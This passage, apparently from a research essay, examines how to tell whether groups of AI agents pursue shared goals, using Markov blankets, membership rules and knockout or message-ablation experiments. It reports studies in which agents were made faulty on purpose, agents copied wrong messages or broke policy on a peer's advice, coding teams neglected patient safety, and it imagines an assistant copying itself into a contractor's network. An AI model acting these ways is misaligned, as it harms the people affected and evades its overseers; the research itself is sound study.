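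Heins and colleagues modeled only the members. Waade and colleagues tried to recover a model of the group itself, using a task in which a player repeatedly picks one of three slot-machine arms. The best arm produced the preferred result 80% of the time and the other two 20%. The player was a committee whose blanket the researchers imposed by hand. One agent passed the latest result to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents, each of which voted for an arm, and another agent made the final choice.

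The researchers then treated the committee as one player and estimated its action precision, α, from the results it saw and the arms it chose. An agent with α near 0 chooses almost at random, and one with a high α nearly always takes the action it rates best.

| Committee | Estimated α of the group |
|---|---|
| Members all have the same α | Equal to the members' α |
| Members' α varies | Rises with the members' average, but more slowly |
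| The arm with the most votes always wins | Much higher than the members' α |
| Members prefer different results | Much lower than the members' α |

In the first two cases and the last, the final agent chose each arm with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The third result shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose each of 100 members independently votes for the best arm 60% of the time and for each of the other two 20% of the time. If the committee chooses in proportion to the votes, it picks the best arm 60% of the time. If it always chooses the arm with the most votes, it picks the best arm almost every time, and so pursues its goal more reliably than any member does.

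The last result is a reason for caution, because a committee of members with strong but opposing preferences looks like one agent that barely cares what happens. The estimates also became unreliable for α above 1, where behavior is so regular that raising α further makes no visible difference. The study gives little evidence about whether the committee had a goal, because the researchers supplied both the blanket and the preferred result, estimated only α, and did not compare different kinds of model.

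### Is the blanket in the world or in the model?

Bruineberg and colleagues think that researchers writing about the free energy principle confuse two kinds of Markov blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model that helps a scientist make calculations. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. The mathematics supports only Pearl blankets. To show that a system has a Friston blanket, a researcher has to add premises about what exists, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the conclusion then depends mostly on those premises.

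Among the five repair agents, agent 3's blanket depends on which agents' messages the model includes. Without agent 2's messages, those of agents 1 and 4 would be enough to separate agent 3 from everything else in the data. Adding agent 2's messages enlarges agent 3's blanket, although no agent has changed.

*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) also distinguishes observing a system from intervening in it, and places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". Suppose agent 5 has repeated agent 4's decision to the customer in every recorded case. We can't tell from the log what agent 5 would tell the customer if someone deleted agent 4's message.

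Some philosophers and scientists resist the sharp division between blankets as useful tools and blankets as real boundaries. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer a continuum between the two, and Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, defend a more realist reading. But Beni and Friston concede much of the objection in a footnote, where they write that models with blankets are idealized and contain distortions that prevent us from drawing direct conclusions about agency from them.

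The objection is less damaging for AI agents than for cells or brains. Software largely determines what counts as a message, so two investigators with the same complete log are likely to choose similar variables. They can then use the data to test whether a proposed blanket separates those variables. If it does, they have still shown only a pattern of dependence. For example, agent 4's messages separate agent 5 from the rest of the repair team, but that is no reason to attribute a goal to agent 5.

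### Rocks, tea and planning ahead

Blankets are also too common to pick out agents, and the evidence for this comes from the theory's supporters. *On Bayesian mechanics* argues that essentially all physical systems have them. It cites results for a broad class of randomly changing systems, in which the probability of finding a blanket approaches one as the system grows. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes an organism as a near-infinite regress of blankets within blankets. Friston and colleagues even apply the idea to rocks, whose interiors "know" in a thin sense that their surroundings are below the melting point of rock, though they don't count rocks as agents.

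If nearly everything has a blanket and reduces surprise, a group of AI agents will pass the test no matter what it does. This objection resembles the one against goals that fit any behavior, because a theorist can always choose a model under which the system's usual states are the expected ones, and then call those states preferred.

Beni and Friston reply by grading systems by temporal depth, meaning how far their models reach into the past and future. We can describe a cup of tea as reducing free energy as it cools to room temperature. But how fast it cools depends only on the current difference in temperature, and nothing in the cup represents what would happen if it did something else. A person who adds cold milk compares possible actions. She can expect the milk to keep the tea from burning her tongue, and she may take a careful sip first to find out how hot it is. Beni and Friston attribute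 advanced goal-directedness only to systems like her, which choose between futures that depend on their own actions.

Beni and Friston group evolution with the tea, as something that doesn't plan. Natural selection produces organisms that suit their surroundings, but it selects among those that exist now and doesn't compare the results of possible future selections. Many of the animals it acts on do plan, so by the same reasoning, a market full of AI agents that each plan a week ahead could have no foresight as a market. Beni and Friston also mention the biologist Ernst Mayr's example of a pride of lionesses, in which some attack while others cut off the prey's escape. This division of labor, by contrast, makes sense only in view of what the prey will do next.

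Temporal depth is a better criterion than having a blanket, but Beni and Friston describe the two ends of the scale without giving a procedure for scoring anything in between. For a team of AI agents, an experimenter could start with announced events. Suppose ten agents share a queue and normally clear 50 jobs an hour, and maintenance will take five of them offline for two hours tomorrow. The team will clear jobs at half its normal rate during that time, so the queue will grow by 50 jobs. A team that only reacts will speed up once the queue is long, while a team with some temporal depth may clear 50 extra jobs today.

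Acting early doesn't show that the team predicts consequences, because it might follow a fixed rule to clear the backlog before any maintenance. So the experimenter could also announce that arrivals will halve during those two hours. The five remaining agents can then keep up, so a team that predicts the consequences has no reason to work ahead. If the team passes both tests, the experimenter still has to find out whether one member did all the predicting.

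### Boundaries that move

Markov blankets also fit moving agents poorly, because a blanket is a fixed set of variables. If the variables are squares on a map, the squares that surround a walker at noon won't surround her an hour later. *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, a post on the Alignment Forum, credits this argument to Sam Eisenstat. According to a note later added to the post, the argument unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. In the comments, a critic proposed that any variable could serve as a blanket if it makes two sets of other variables independent, whether or not it cuts the causal diagram in two. The reply was that every model still has some variables, and that the problem returns if we don't know in advance where the agent will be.

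This problem is especially severe for groups of AI agents, since a lead agent may start twenty subagents in the morning and shut them down by noon. Even one new link can change a blanket. If agent 3 in the repair team starts to write to agent 5 directly, m₅ joins agent 3's blanket, which then contains every other message and leaves nothing outside. In logs pooled from before and after the change, the old blanket would no longer separate agent 3 from agent 5.

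An analyst can reduce the difficulty by treating each message in each round as a separate variable and recording who could contact whom. The independence claims then hold round by round, but they don't determine whether Tuesday's set of agents is the same group as Monday's. Analysts who draw the boundary in other ways also have to settle that question.

### Applying the criterion to deployed agents

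Waade and colleagues list three requirements for fitting a model to a group. The group's observations and actions must be identifiable at every time step, at least one plausible kind of model must be available for its environment, and its behavior must differ depending on which model is right.

For deployed AI agents, the first requirement calls for a time-stamped log of everything each agent receives and sends, including web pages and files as well as messages. Two agents that read the same web page or edit the same file can affect each other or respond to the same news without exchanging messages. If the log omits the page or file, the agents will seem linked for no apparent reason. The log also needs to show when agents start or stop and when their instructions change.

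The amount of data needed to test a Markov blanket grows quickly with the blanket's size. Three yes-or-no messages have 8 possible combinations of values, and an analyst has to check that the inside and outside are independent within each one. Twenty such messages have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so most would never occur in an ordinary log. The analyst would have to summarize the messages, and a poor summary can make the inside and outside look dependent when they are independent given the full messages, or independent when they are not.

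Logs of routine work may also fail the third requirement, because rival goals often lead to the same routine behavior. Waade and colleagues point out that in simulations, researchers can design the environment so that rival models predict different behavior. An operator can't easily arrange this with real customers, but could with a copy of the team and simulated customers.

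## Deciding which AI systems and people belong to the collective

To copy a team of agents for a test, an operator has to decide what belongs to the team, and this decision can change the conclusion about what the team is trying to do.

### Three traders and their supervisor

In a hypothetical case, a firm supplies cafés with coffee, cocoa and sugar. Three AI agents, one for each product, buy from wholesalers and sell to the cafés at prices fixed by contract for the month. Each agent has instructions to fill as many orders as its budget allows. The agents record every price and trade in a shared file. A human supervisor reads the file and resets the budgets each morning.

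On an ordinary day, each agent spends $2,000 of its $3,000 budget and sells the goods for $2,100, so the firm makes $300. Then the wholesale price of cocoa rises, and the firm loses 10 cents on every dollar it spends on cocoa. The cafés can't get cocoa as cheaply anywhere else, so they order more of it. The cocoa agent spends its whole $3,000 and loses $300, so the firm loses $100 that day. The next morning the supervisor cuts the cocoa budget to zero, and the firm makes $200.

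Whether "it" pursues profit depends on who is in the group:

- The three agents and their file don't pursue profit. They sold cocoa at a loss all day and would have gone on doing so. They pursue filled orders.
- With the supervisor, the group plausibly does pursue profit, since a loss led to a change that ended it.
- With the cafés as well, the claim is hard to defend. The cafés' extra orders raised the loss on cocoa from $200 to $300.

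### Four rules for membership

Under the broadest rule, the group includes everything that affects the outcome. The agents, the file, the supervisor and the cafés all belong to it. So does the wholesaler that raised the price of cocoa, because the firm's profit depends on that price, and the group would then include the source of the disturbance it overcame.

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a stricter rule in 2007, called mutual manipulability, for deciding what belongs to a mechanism such as a nerve circuit. A part belongs if we can change what the whole does by changing the part, and change the part by changing what the whole does. Critics objected that nobody can change the whole alone and watch a part follow, because any change to the whole already is a change to some of its parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, therefore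 treat the whole as a process with a start and an end, such as a worm backing away after a tap on the head. Three experiments together show that a part belongs:

- Block the part, start the process, and see whether the end changes.
- Set off the part by itself, and see whether the end follows.
- Start the process, and see whether the part becomes active.

The part's activity must also be of the same kind, and within an overlapping range, in all three.

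Suppose the process starts when cocoa begins to lose money and ends when the firm stops buying it. The supervisor passes the test for three reasons. She cuts the cocoa budget when cocoa loses money. If she is away and the old budgets stand, the buying continues. If someone persuades her to cut the cocoa budget on an ordinary day, the buying stops. The file also passes, because she would miss a loss if someone erased it from the file and would act on a false one if someone added it. The cocoa agent passes because she relies on its entries.

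The cafés fail the test. They order more cocoa when it gets expensive elsewhere, but holding their orders at the usual level wouldn't stop the supervisor from cutting the budget. The firm would stop buying if they all stopped ordering, but they don't stop ordering when the price rises, so the experiments would not match. The coffee and sugar agents don't belong either, because they play no part in ending a loss on cocoa, though the sugar agent would belong if sugar were losing money. Craver and colleagues accept that membership depends on what the group is doing, since in their view there is no mechanism of the worm as such, only mechanisms of the things it does.

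They also accept that their test misses some parts. A person with two kidneys can lose one with little change because the other takes over. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal spindle is essential, but nobody can move the bicycle by activating the bracket. The software that enforces the firm's budgets is like the bracket. It works the same way every day, but a budget cut would stop nothing without it.

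Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that a test that can only admit parts doesn't draw a boundary, because something that fails it may still be a part. Craver's original rule did exclude things, because it counted a part as irrelevant if changing the part didn't change the whole and changing the whole didn't change the part. That rule excludes the coffee and sugar agents from the cocoa correction. It doesn't settle whether the cafés belong, as they respond to the price rise but not in a way that ends the loss. Baumgartner and Casini also argue that the new test finds only ordinary causes between a start and an end, and Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, reaches a similar conclusion. This objection matters less for AI agents, because an investigator mainly wants to know which parts help produce the correction.

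Another rule counts as members only those who correct the same error. If the error is a loss, the supervisor is the only member, and the agents are tools she uses. If the error is an unfilled order, the agents may qualify without her. For example, when a wholesaler runs out of stock, one agent may note it in the shared file so that the others buy elsewhere. This rule is circular, because we need to know the error to identify the members, and we wanted to identify the members to find the goal. An investigator can avoid this problem by creating several kinds of error and recording who responds to each.

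The last rule is to choose the smallest set that, modeled as one agent, predicts the firm's purchases as well as any larger set does. Jørgensen and colleagues let the modeler choose which decisions to merge, and this rule is one way to do so. Over a single day, the three agents are enough, because "fill as many orders as the budget allows" predicts every purchase. Over a month the budgets change, so the set has to include the supervisor. Including the file doesn't improve the predictions if we already know the profits.

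| Rule | Cocoa agent | Coffee and sugar agents | File | Supervisor | Cafés |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a difference to profit | In | In | In | In | In |
| Mutual manipulability, for ending the cocoa loss | In | Out | In | In | Undecided |
| Corrects the loss | Out | Out | Out | In | Out |
| Predicts a month's purchases | In | In | Out | In | Out |

Only the supervisor is in under every rule.

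### Groups that carry information forward

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, try to find boundaries without mentioning goals. They wanted a method that visitors to another planet could use without knowing what life there looks like, so it couldn't depend on features such as cell membranes. On their account, an individual is a collection of things that carries information from its own past into its future. Their central quantity is

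I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) = H(Sₙ₊₁) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ)

where Sₙ is the system's state at step n, H(Sₙ₊₁) is the uncertainty about its next state, and H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ) is the uncertainty that remains once we know its present state. The result is in bits, and it is zero if the present state is no help in predicting the next one.

In the firm's case, suppose cocoa is profitable on a random half of all days. Each evening the file records whether cocoa was profitable that day, and the supervisor lets the cocoa agent buy the next day only if it was.

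| System | Bits carried to the next day |
|---|---|
| Cocoa agent | 0 |
| Cocoa agent and file | 1 |
| Cocoa agent, file and supervisor | 1 |
| All of these and a café that orders every other day | 2 |

The agent decides whether to buy each day based on the previous day's price, so its state today doesn't predict its state tomorrow. All the information about tomorrow comes from outside the agent. Krakauer and colleagues measure this outside contribution separately, as I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), where Sₙ is the state of the system and Eₙ is the state of the environment. For the agent alone, it is 1 bit. Counting the file as part of the system makes that bit internal. Including the supervisor adds no information because she only acts on the file.

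The café adds one bit because its order today determines whether it orders tomorrow, though it has nothing to do with cocoa. Krakauer and colleagues prove that their measure never falls as a system grows, so it can't mark a boundary unless we penalize size, and they leave open which penalty to use. A penalty may not help here, since the café alone carries as much information as the agent and the file together.

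Bourrat argues in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality* that the measure reflects association, not causation. For example, if the firm's file has a backup that nobody reads, the agent and the backup together also carry 1 bit, even though deleting the backup would not change what the firm does. Bourrat derives a causal version of the measure.

### Agency relative to a frame

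The boundary may be only one of several choices that affect whether a group is judged to pursue a goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts to pursue it. They argue that an observer must make a choice before judging each of these, and they call these choices together a reference frame.

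- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the causal model includes.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so the observer needs a principle for ignoring empty goals.
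- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

The cocoa agent is a good example of the last choice. Its purchases vary with its budget and orders, but its rule never does.

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and they leave a formal proof to later work. They also call the choices behind a frame arbitrary. That is a stronger claim, because a bad choice of boundary leads to bad predictions, just as a bad choice of goal does. For example, anyone who leaves out the supervisor will mispredict the next day's cocoa purchases unless someone else supplies the budgets.

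Two observers moving relative to each other disagree about a ball's speed, but each can work out what the other will measure. Abel and colleagues don't yet have a general rule for translating between frames in this way when judging agency. In the firm, however, the translation is easy, because a budget that comes from outside in the three-agent frame is the supervisor's decision in the larger one.

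### Orchestrators, tools, operators and copies

**Orchestrators.** The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent system to include the mechanisms that assign tasks, resolve conflicts and handle failures. An orchestrator that hands out work in a fixed order is like the bicycle's bracket, which is necessary but does no adjusting. An orchestrator that reassigns work when an agent fails is part of the correction and should pass Craver's test. If the firm replaced its supervisor with an AI orchestrator that cut the same budgets, the orchestrator would belong to the collective for the same reasons.

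The survey counts shared tools and memory as part of the system rather than its environment. A file isn't a member, since it is neither an AI system nor a person, but it can still be part of how a collective corrects itself. Philosophers argue about similar cases in humans. Baumgartner and Casini cite a paper that used the revised manipulability test to argue that a wearable holographic display is part of the process by which a person predicts a protein's structure.

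Memory can also tie agents together. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, a forum post, suggests that we might sometimes treat everything that uses one memory bank as a single AI, because it has common knowledge and can more easily share plans. But sharing a source of information isn't enough. All three agents may read a wholesaler's price list, but only the wholesaler can change it, whereas the agents write to the file and later act on what they wrote.

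The supervisor responds to losses every morning, so her response is a regular part of the behavior we are trying to explain. If an engineer restarts a crashed agent once, the restart is better treated as an outside intervention. Many cases fall between these, and the survey lists human support among the resources that agents share. It helps to ask whether the person would have stepped in if the same problem had come up on another day. Someone who has only the agents' logs may not know that a person was involved.

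**Copies that never communicate.** If ten firms use copies of one trading model and all ten copies stop buying cocoa on the same morning, that is weak evidence that the copies act together. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways of framing an AI "self", including a model's weights, a single running instance and a collective, so "the same AI" can mean several things.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses a view on which instances of one model count as one mind if they share a character. The main objection is that the instances have no psychological connection, and two of them can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. To share a goal, the group would need more than a shared character. For example, if ten firms each ran a copy of the model and one copy crashed, the other nine would have no reason to fill that firm's orders.

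The forum post also shows that shared weights and shared aims don't always go together. A developer could train two different models, such as Claude and GPT, to take turns as if they were one player with one reward. A developer could also train two instances of one model on different parts of a math problem and reward them only if their combined work solves it. These instances might learn to complement each other without exchanging messages, so a lack of messages alone doesn't prove that copies are separate.

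### Whether disagreement undermines the verdict

A critic could argue that if the verdict changes with the boundary, the group has no real goal. One reply is that only one boundary is right, and verdicts based on the others are mistaken. López-Díaz and Gershenson support something like this for living things, which produce and maintain the constraints that keep them going. By their standard, the three traders have no boundary of their own, since the firm pays for their computers and would restart them after a crash. The firm as a whole comes closer to meeting the standard. But the standard would exclude most teams of AI agents, including ones that reliably get past obstacles, so it gives little help in predicting or stopping them.

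Another reply is that there are several boundaries, one inside another. Krakauer and colleagues allow for this, as with organelles in cells and cells in bodies. The three agents aim to fill orders, and they are part of a larger group that pursues profit. These claims are about different systems, so they don't conflict. Both imply that if the supervisor is ill and the old budgets stay in place, the firm will keep losing money on cocoa.

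A collective's boundary may also depend on the question being asked. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs "thin" identity, which links each action to a responsible human, and "thick" identity, which picks out AI agents with stable, coherent goals that penalties could influence. At the trading firm, the responsible human would be the supervisor or the owner, but the agents that penalties could influence may be a different set.

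One proposed solution is a new kind of corporation that humans own and AIs run. It would hold the money and computing power that its AIs need, so the AIs in charge would have good reason to share control only with others that have the same goals. Corporations that shared control carelessly would tend to go broke. If this worked, control over resources would mark the boundary of the collective. At the trading firm, the collective would include the agents and the supervisor but not the cafés. However, no such corporation was available to test, and the law would be partly creating these boundaries rather than only identifying them.

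The last two replies are compatible because a specific question, such as which parts we must change to keep the firm buying cocoa at a loss, has a factual answer that experiments can settle. Disagreement about the boundary therefore undermines the claim "it pursues profit", but not "the agents and their supervisor pursue profit", which names the members.

We should trust a verdict less if it changes when we add or remove something trivial, such as the unread backup, or if the investigator chose the members after seeing the results. Almost any team will seem to pursue what its supervisor wants if we include a supervisor who corrects it every morning, so the investigator should name the members before the test begins.

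## Removing, replacing and isolating members

Once an investigator has identified the members of a collective, they can change those members and observe the effect on the outcome. If the group pursues the outcome, the other members should make up for the loss of one. The outcome can also recover for other reasons, so each experiment needs a comparison that shows what would have happened anyway.

### Four designs and their controls

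The experimenter first saves the group's state, including its files and message history, and makes several copies. They change one copy and leave at least two unchanged to measure how much the group's behavior can vary between runs. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, compared unchanged copies of simulated markets. The copies gave the same answers in 94–98% of calls when the researchers ran the models themselves, but in only 23–45% when they used OpenAI's models through its online service. An effect no larger than this variation is not evidence that the change mattered.

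In a knockout, the experimenter removes a member and lets the rest carry on. The control is a copy of the group in which the same member stops and restarts, so that both copies are interrupted. The result is positive if the group still produces the outcome and the remaining members work differently from their counterparts in the control. In that case, the removed member was not producing the outcome alone, and the group was not just relying on spare capacity.

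In a replacement, the experimenter puts something else in one member's role. The control is a fresh copy of the same model with the same instructions and history. If the group still succeeds with a different model, its success doesn't depend on the members being copies of one another. The experimenter can also replace a member with one that works against the outcome. If the group succeeds anyway, it doesn't need every member to work toward the outcome. But nine members can outvote a tenth without adjusting, so the experimenter still has to check whether the others changed what they did.

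Communication ablation means cutting or scrambling the messages between members. The best control is a placebo message with the same format and length but no useful content. The test is informative when the group reaches the outcome with real messages but fails with placebos, because this shows that the members were not each securing the outcome separately.

The experimenter can also leave the members alone and disturb the outcome, for example by adding 20 jobs to a queue. The control is a similar disturbance that doesn't threaten the outcome. If the group responds only when the outcome is threatened, its response is not a general reaction to surprises.

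### Four interventions on the queue

An experimenter could use these designs on the ten agents whose queue stays near 100 jobs, with about 50 arriving an hour, to tell the three explanations apart. To get definite predictions, suppose that

- the throttle lets in one job an hour fewer for every 2 jobs above 100, and one more for every 2 below;
- an agent that adjusts on its own clears 5 jobs an hour, plus one for every 20 jobs above 100 and minus one for every 20 below;
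- agents that exchange messages reassign work until the queue is back at 100.

| Intervention | Throttle | Agents speed up separately | Agents divide work by messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove two agents, so the other eight must clear 6.25 an hour each to keep up | Each still clears 5; queue settles near 120 | Each clears 6.25; queue settles near 125 | They average 6.25; queue stays near 100 |
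| Fix arrivals at 60 an hour | Queue grows by 10 an hour | Queue settles near 120 | Queue returns to 100 |
| Cut the messages | No change | No change | Nobody reassigns work; queue drifts |
| Show five agents a queue 20 jobs too long | No change | Queue settles near 90 | 100 if they recount, 90 if they average their readings |

After the first intervention, an experimenter could learn little from the queue's length alone. It varies by about 10 jobs by chance, so the experimenter couldn't distinguish a queue of 120 jobs from one of 125. Measuring the agents' output would settle the question, because each agent still clears 5 jobs an hour under the throttle.

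Fixing the arrivals rules out the throttle, but a queue that settles at 120 still has two explanations. Each agent may be speeding up on its own, or the agents may be working together to keep the wait at two hours, the time it takes to clear 120 jobs at 60 an hour. Removing two agents distinguishes these explanations. With arrivals back at 50 jobs an hour, a team aiming for a two-hour wait would return the queue to 100.

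Cutting off messages between the agents may have no visible effect for hours if 50 jobs arrive each hour and the agents clear 50. The experimenter will get an answer sooner by holding arrivals at 60 an hour before cutting the messages. If the queue stays steady with messages and grows by 10 jobs an hour without them, the agents needed the messages to adjust to the higher load.

When a false reading misleads five agents, the queue falls to 90 whether the agents speed up separately or pool their readings by taking an average. It therefore matters who does the extra work. If the agents speed up separately, the five misled agents end up clearing 5.5 jobs an hour and the others 4.5. If they pool their readings, the misled agents have no reason to work faster than the rest.

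### What can spoil a knockout

Redundancy can hide what a member does. Suppose two of the ten agents each check that no job is done twice. Removing either one changes nothing, so an experimenter who removes agents one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing agents in pairs would reveal their role, and ten agents make only 45 pairs.

Agents may also change their behavior just because they know that a member has left. If the software announces that two agents have left, the others may speed up whatever the length of the queue. The experimenter can check this by announcing a departure that never happened. If all ten agents then clear 6.25 jobs an hour each, the queue will shrink by 12.5 jobs an hour. A group that keeps the queue near 100 should soon slow down again, while a group that only reacts to the announcement will empty it in eight hours.

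In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) avoided the second problem by not telling the other agents that one was faulty. They tested six team designs built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In some runs they rewrote one agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, and in others they inserted errors directly into its messages. The teams wrote code, solved math problems, translated sentences and judged texts.

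| Team structure | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical, with one agent above others who talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat, with everyone talking to everyone | 10.5% |
| Linear, with each agent passing work to the next | 23.7% |

The researchers attribute the hierarchical teams' resilience to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same answer. With this redundancy, the agent may only be picking the best version, as it would have done without a fault, so a small drop in performance is weak evidence that a team adjusts to faults. Some hierarchical and flat teams did better with errors inserted, by up to 12.1%.

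Some of the GPT-3.5 agents that the researchers had told to make mistakes gradually stopped making them, because they followed their teammates' requests for corrections instead. A group that gets a contrary member to cooperate is showing persistence, but Huang and colleagues attribute the change to the model's trouble keeping track of conflicting instructions in a long conversation. GPT-4o agents kept to their instructions much better.

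A contrary member can also influence the rest of the group. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes experiments in which a model answered questions with no message from another agent, with that agent's real message, or with a message that reached the opposite conclusion. Among questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly, a wrong message changed its answer in up to 32% of cases. In 94% of the harmful cases examined, the model copied the wrong answer it had received. A group whose members copy one another in this way may reach the contrary member's outcome instead of its own.

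Replacing members with capable models from another family can also disrupt a team. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, had teams of three play a survival game that scores ordinary progress separately from joint tasks, such as two agents mining the same rock at once. On average, six mixed teams scored 3.3 percentage points lower on joint tasks and 1.1 points higher on ordinary progress than the average of what each model scored alongside copies of itself. One mixed team scored 5.0% of the possible reward on joint tasks with Gemini as its warrior and 8.6% when the three models swapped roles, though both scores were below the 11.9% average for unmixed teams. An experimenter who replaces a member should therefore try the replacement in more than one role.

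### Problems that each member leaves to the others

Knocking out a member tests whether the others will do its work. In some teams, work that isn't assigned to any member goes undone, even when each member would have done it alone. *Aligning AI Teams* reports experiments that compared one coding agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. A manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another.

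One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching 95% of cases and a cost goal of $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each. The researchers typically ran each model about 30 times in each arrangement.

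The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

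To find out why the sepsis teams did worse, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of the gap remained after accounting for each behavior.

| Accounting for | Single agent's advantage over the team |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 points |
| Testing | 18 points |
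| Testing and noticing | 17 points |
| Testing, noticing and trying to fix | 4 points |

The three behaviors account for 84% of the gap, and most of the reduction comes from the last one. These figures are consistent with diffusion of responsibility, but they are only correlations. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

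The interventions are stronger evidence. Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised it by 32. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

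These teams resemble the ten people who all want a bill to pass and don't write a second letter when one of them forgets. The Mythos Preview teams also tested the complete program less often, although a team that cared mainly about cost would have had good reason to test it. This is evidence that they weren't pursuing the other goal, even though a program that treats fewer patients costs less.

To test whether a team achieves more than one agent could with the same budget, *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the team's performance by that of the best single agent. A ratio above 1 shows a gain from working together. Without this control, an experimenter might credit collaboration for a gain that came from extra computing. The ratio measures only performance, so a team that scores below 1 may still be pursuing a goal, but inefficiently.

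### Cutting messages and replacing them with placebos

Agents can send informative messages that other agents don't use. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on small games in which each could send a message before both moved. The agents' messages predicted their own next moves, which looks like cooperation. The researchers then replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, throughout training. The original messages still predicted the sender's moves almost as well, with a score of 0.198 instead of 0.202 in the smallest games, because the same network produced both the messages and the moves.

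A better test is to change the message and see whether the receiver's choice changes. In about 89% of the smallest games, changing the message made almost no difference. Lowe and colleagues also warn against setting messages to zero after training, because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs and the agents may fail even if the messages never contained anything useful.

The result of zeroing messages is easier to interpret when it does little harm. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), zeroing them lowered the success rate of a pair of trained agents from 89.4% to 88.6% on a small grid that both could see in full. A drop of less than one point suggests that the agents hardly needed the messages, although the paper presents it as confirmation that they used them.

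Language models also react to irrelevant text. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), giving a model a helper's message about a different question changed between 4% and 30% of its answers. Some agents exchange internal activity instead of text. For these, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) presents a test that separates the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message at all.

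*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) uses a careful version of this test for office tasks, such as approving a payment. Zhu saved a discussion of each task among three agents. A fourth agent then received the real recommendation, a neutral placebo in the same format, or nothing, and chose to check the requirements before acting, act without checking, or do nothing. Because the discussion was identical each time, only the message to the fourth agent could differ. Zhu tested four models on 48 pairs of tasks, five times each.

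| Message to the fourth agent | Completed the task when it was safe | Broke policy when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 96.5% | 21.4% |
| Placebo | 65.9% | 5.0% |
| None | 55.9% | 1.0% |

Even the placebo message raised completion by 10 points. Without this comparison, Zhu would have credited the content of the real message with an effect that any message had. The fourth agent's choice also varied in 7.3% of cases when it received the same prompt several times, so chance played a part too.

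In a follow-up, Zhu found that the harm came almost entirely from recommendations to act directly. The fourth agent broke policy in 218 of 219 such cases, compared with 21 with a placebo. The messages mattered, but this is better evidence that one agent followed another's advice than that the four pursued a goal together. In a separate set of tasks where only the other agents knew how to complete a required check, real messages raised safe completion from 14.6% to 88.7%. Those tasks were designed so that messages would help, so the result mainly shows that the method can detect helpful messages.

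In Tessera and colleagues' survival game, removing messages lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on joint tasks from 17.5% to 5.3%, and Gemma 4's from 8.8% to 3.8%. Scores on ordinary progress changed much less, with Gemini's falling from 13.8% to 11.6% and Gemma's rising from 7.3% to 8.3%, so losing the messages did not simply confuse the agents. Gemini's messages often proposed a shared target, assigned actions to teammates or settled when to act, which the joint tasks required.

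If an outcome survives when messages between agents are cut, it may still be a joint one, because the agents may coordinate through a shared file, queue or result. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of agents guessed numbers that should add up to a hidden target. They could not communicate, and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. To succeed, as many groups did, the agents had to behave differently from one another, because the total would swing back and forth if they all made the same correction.

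### Forcing a price cut

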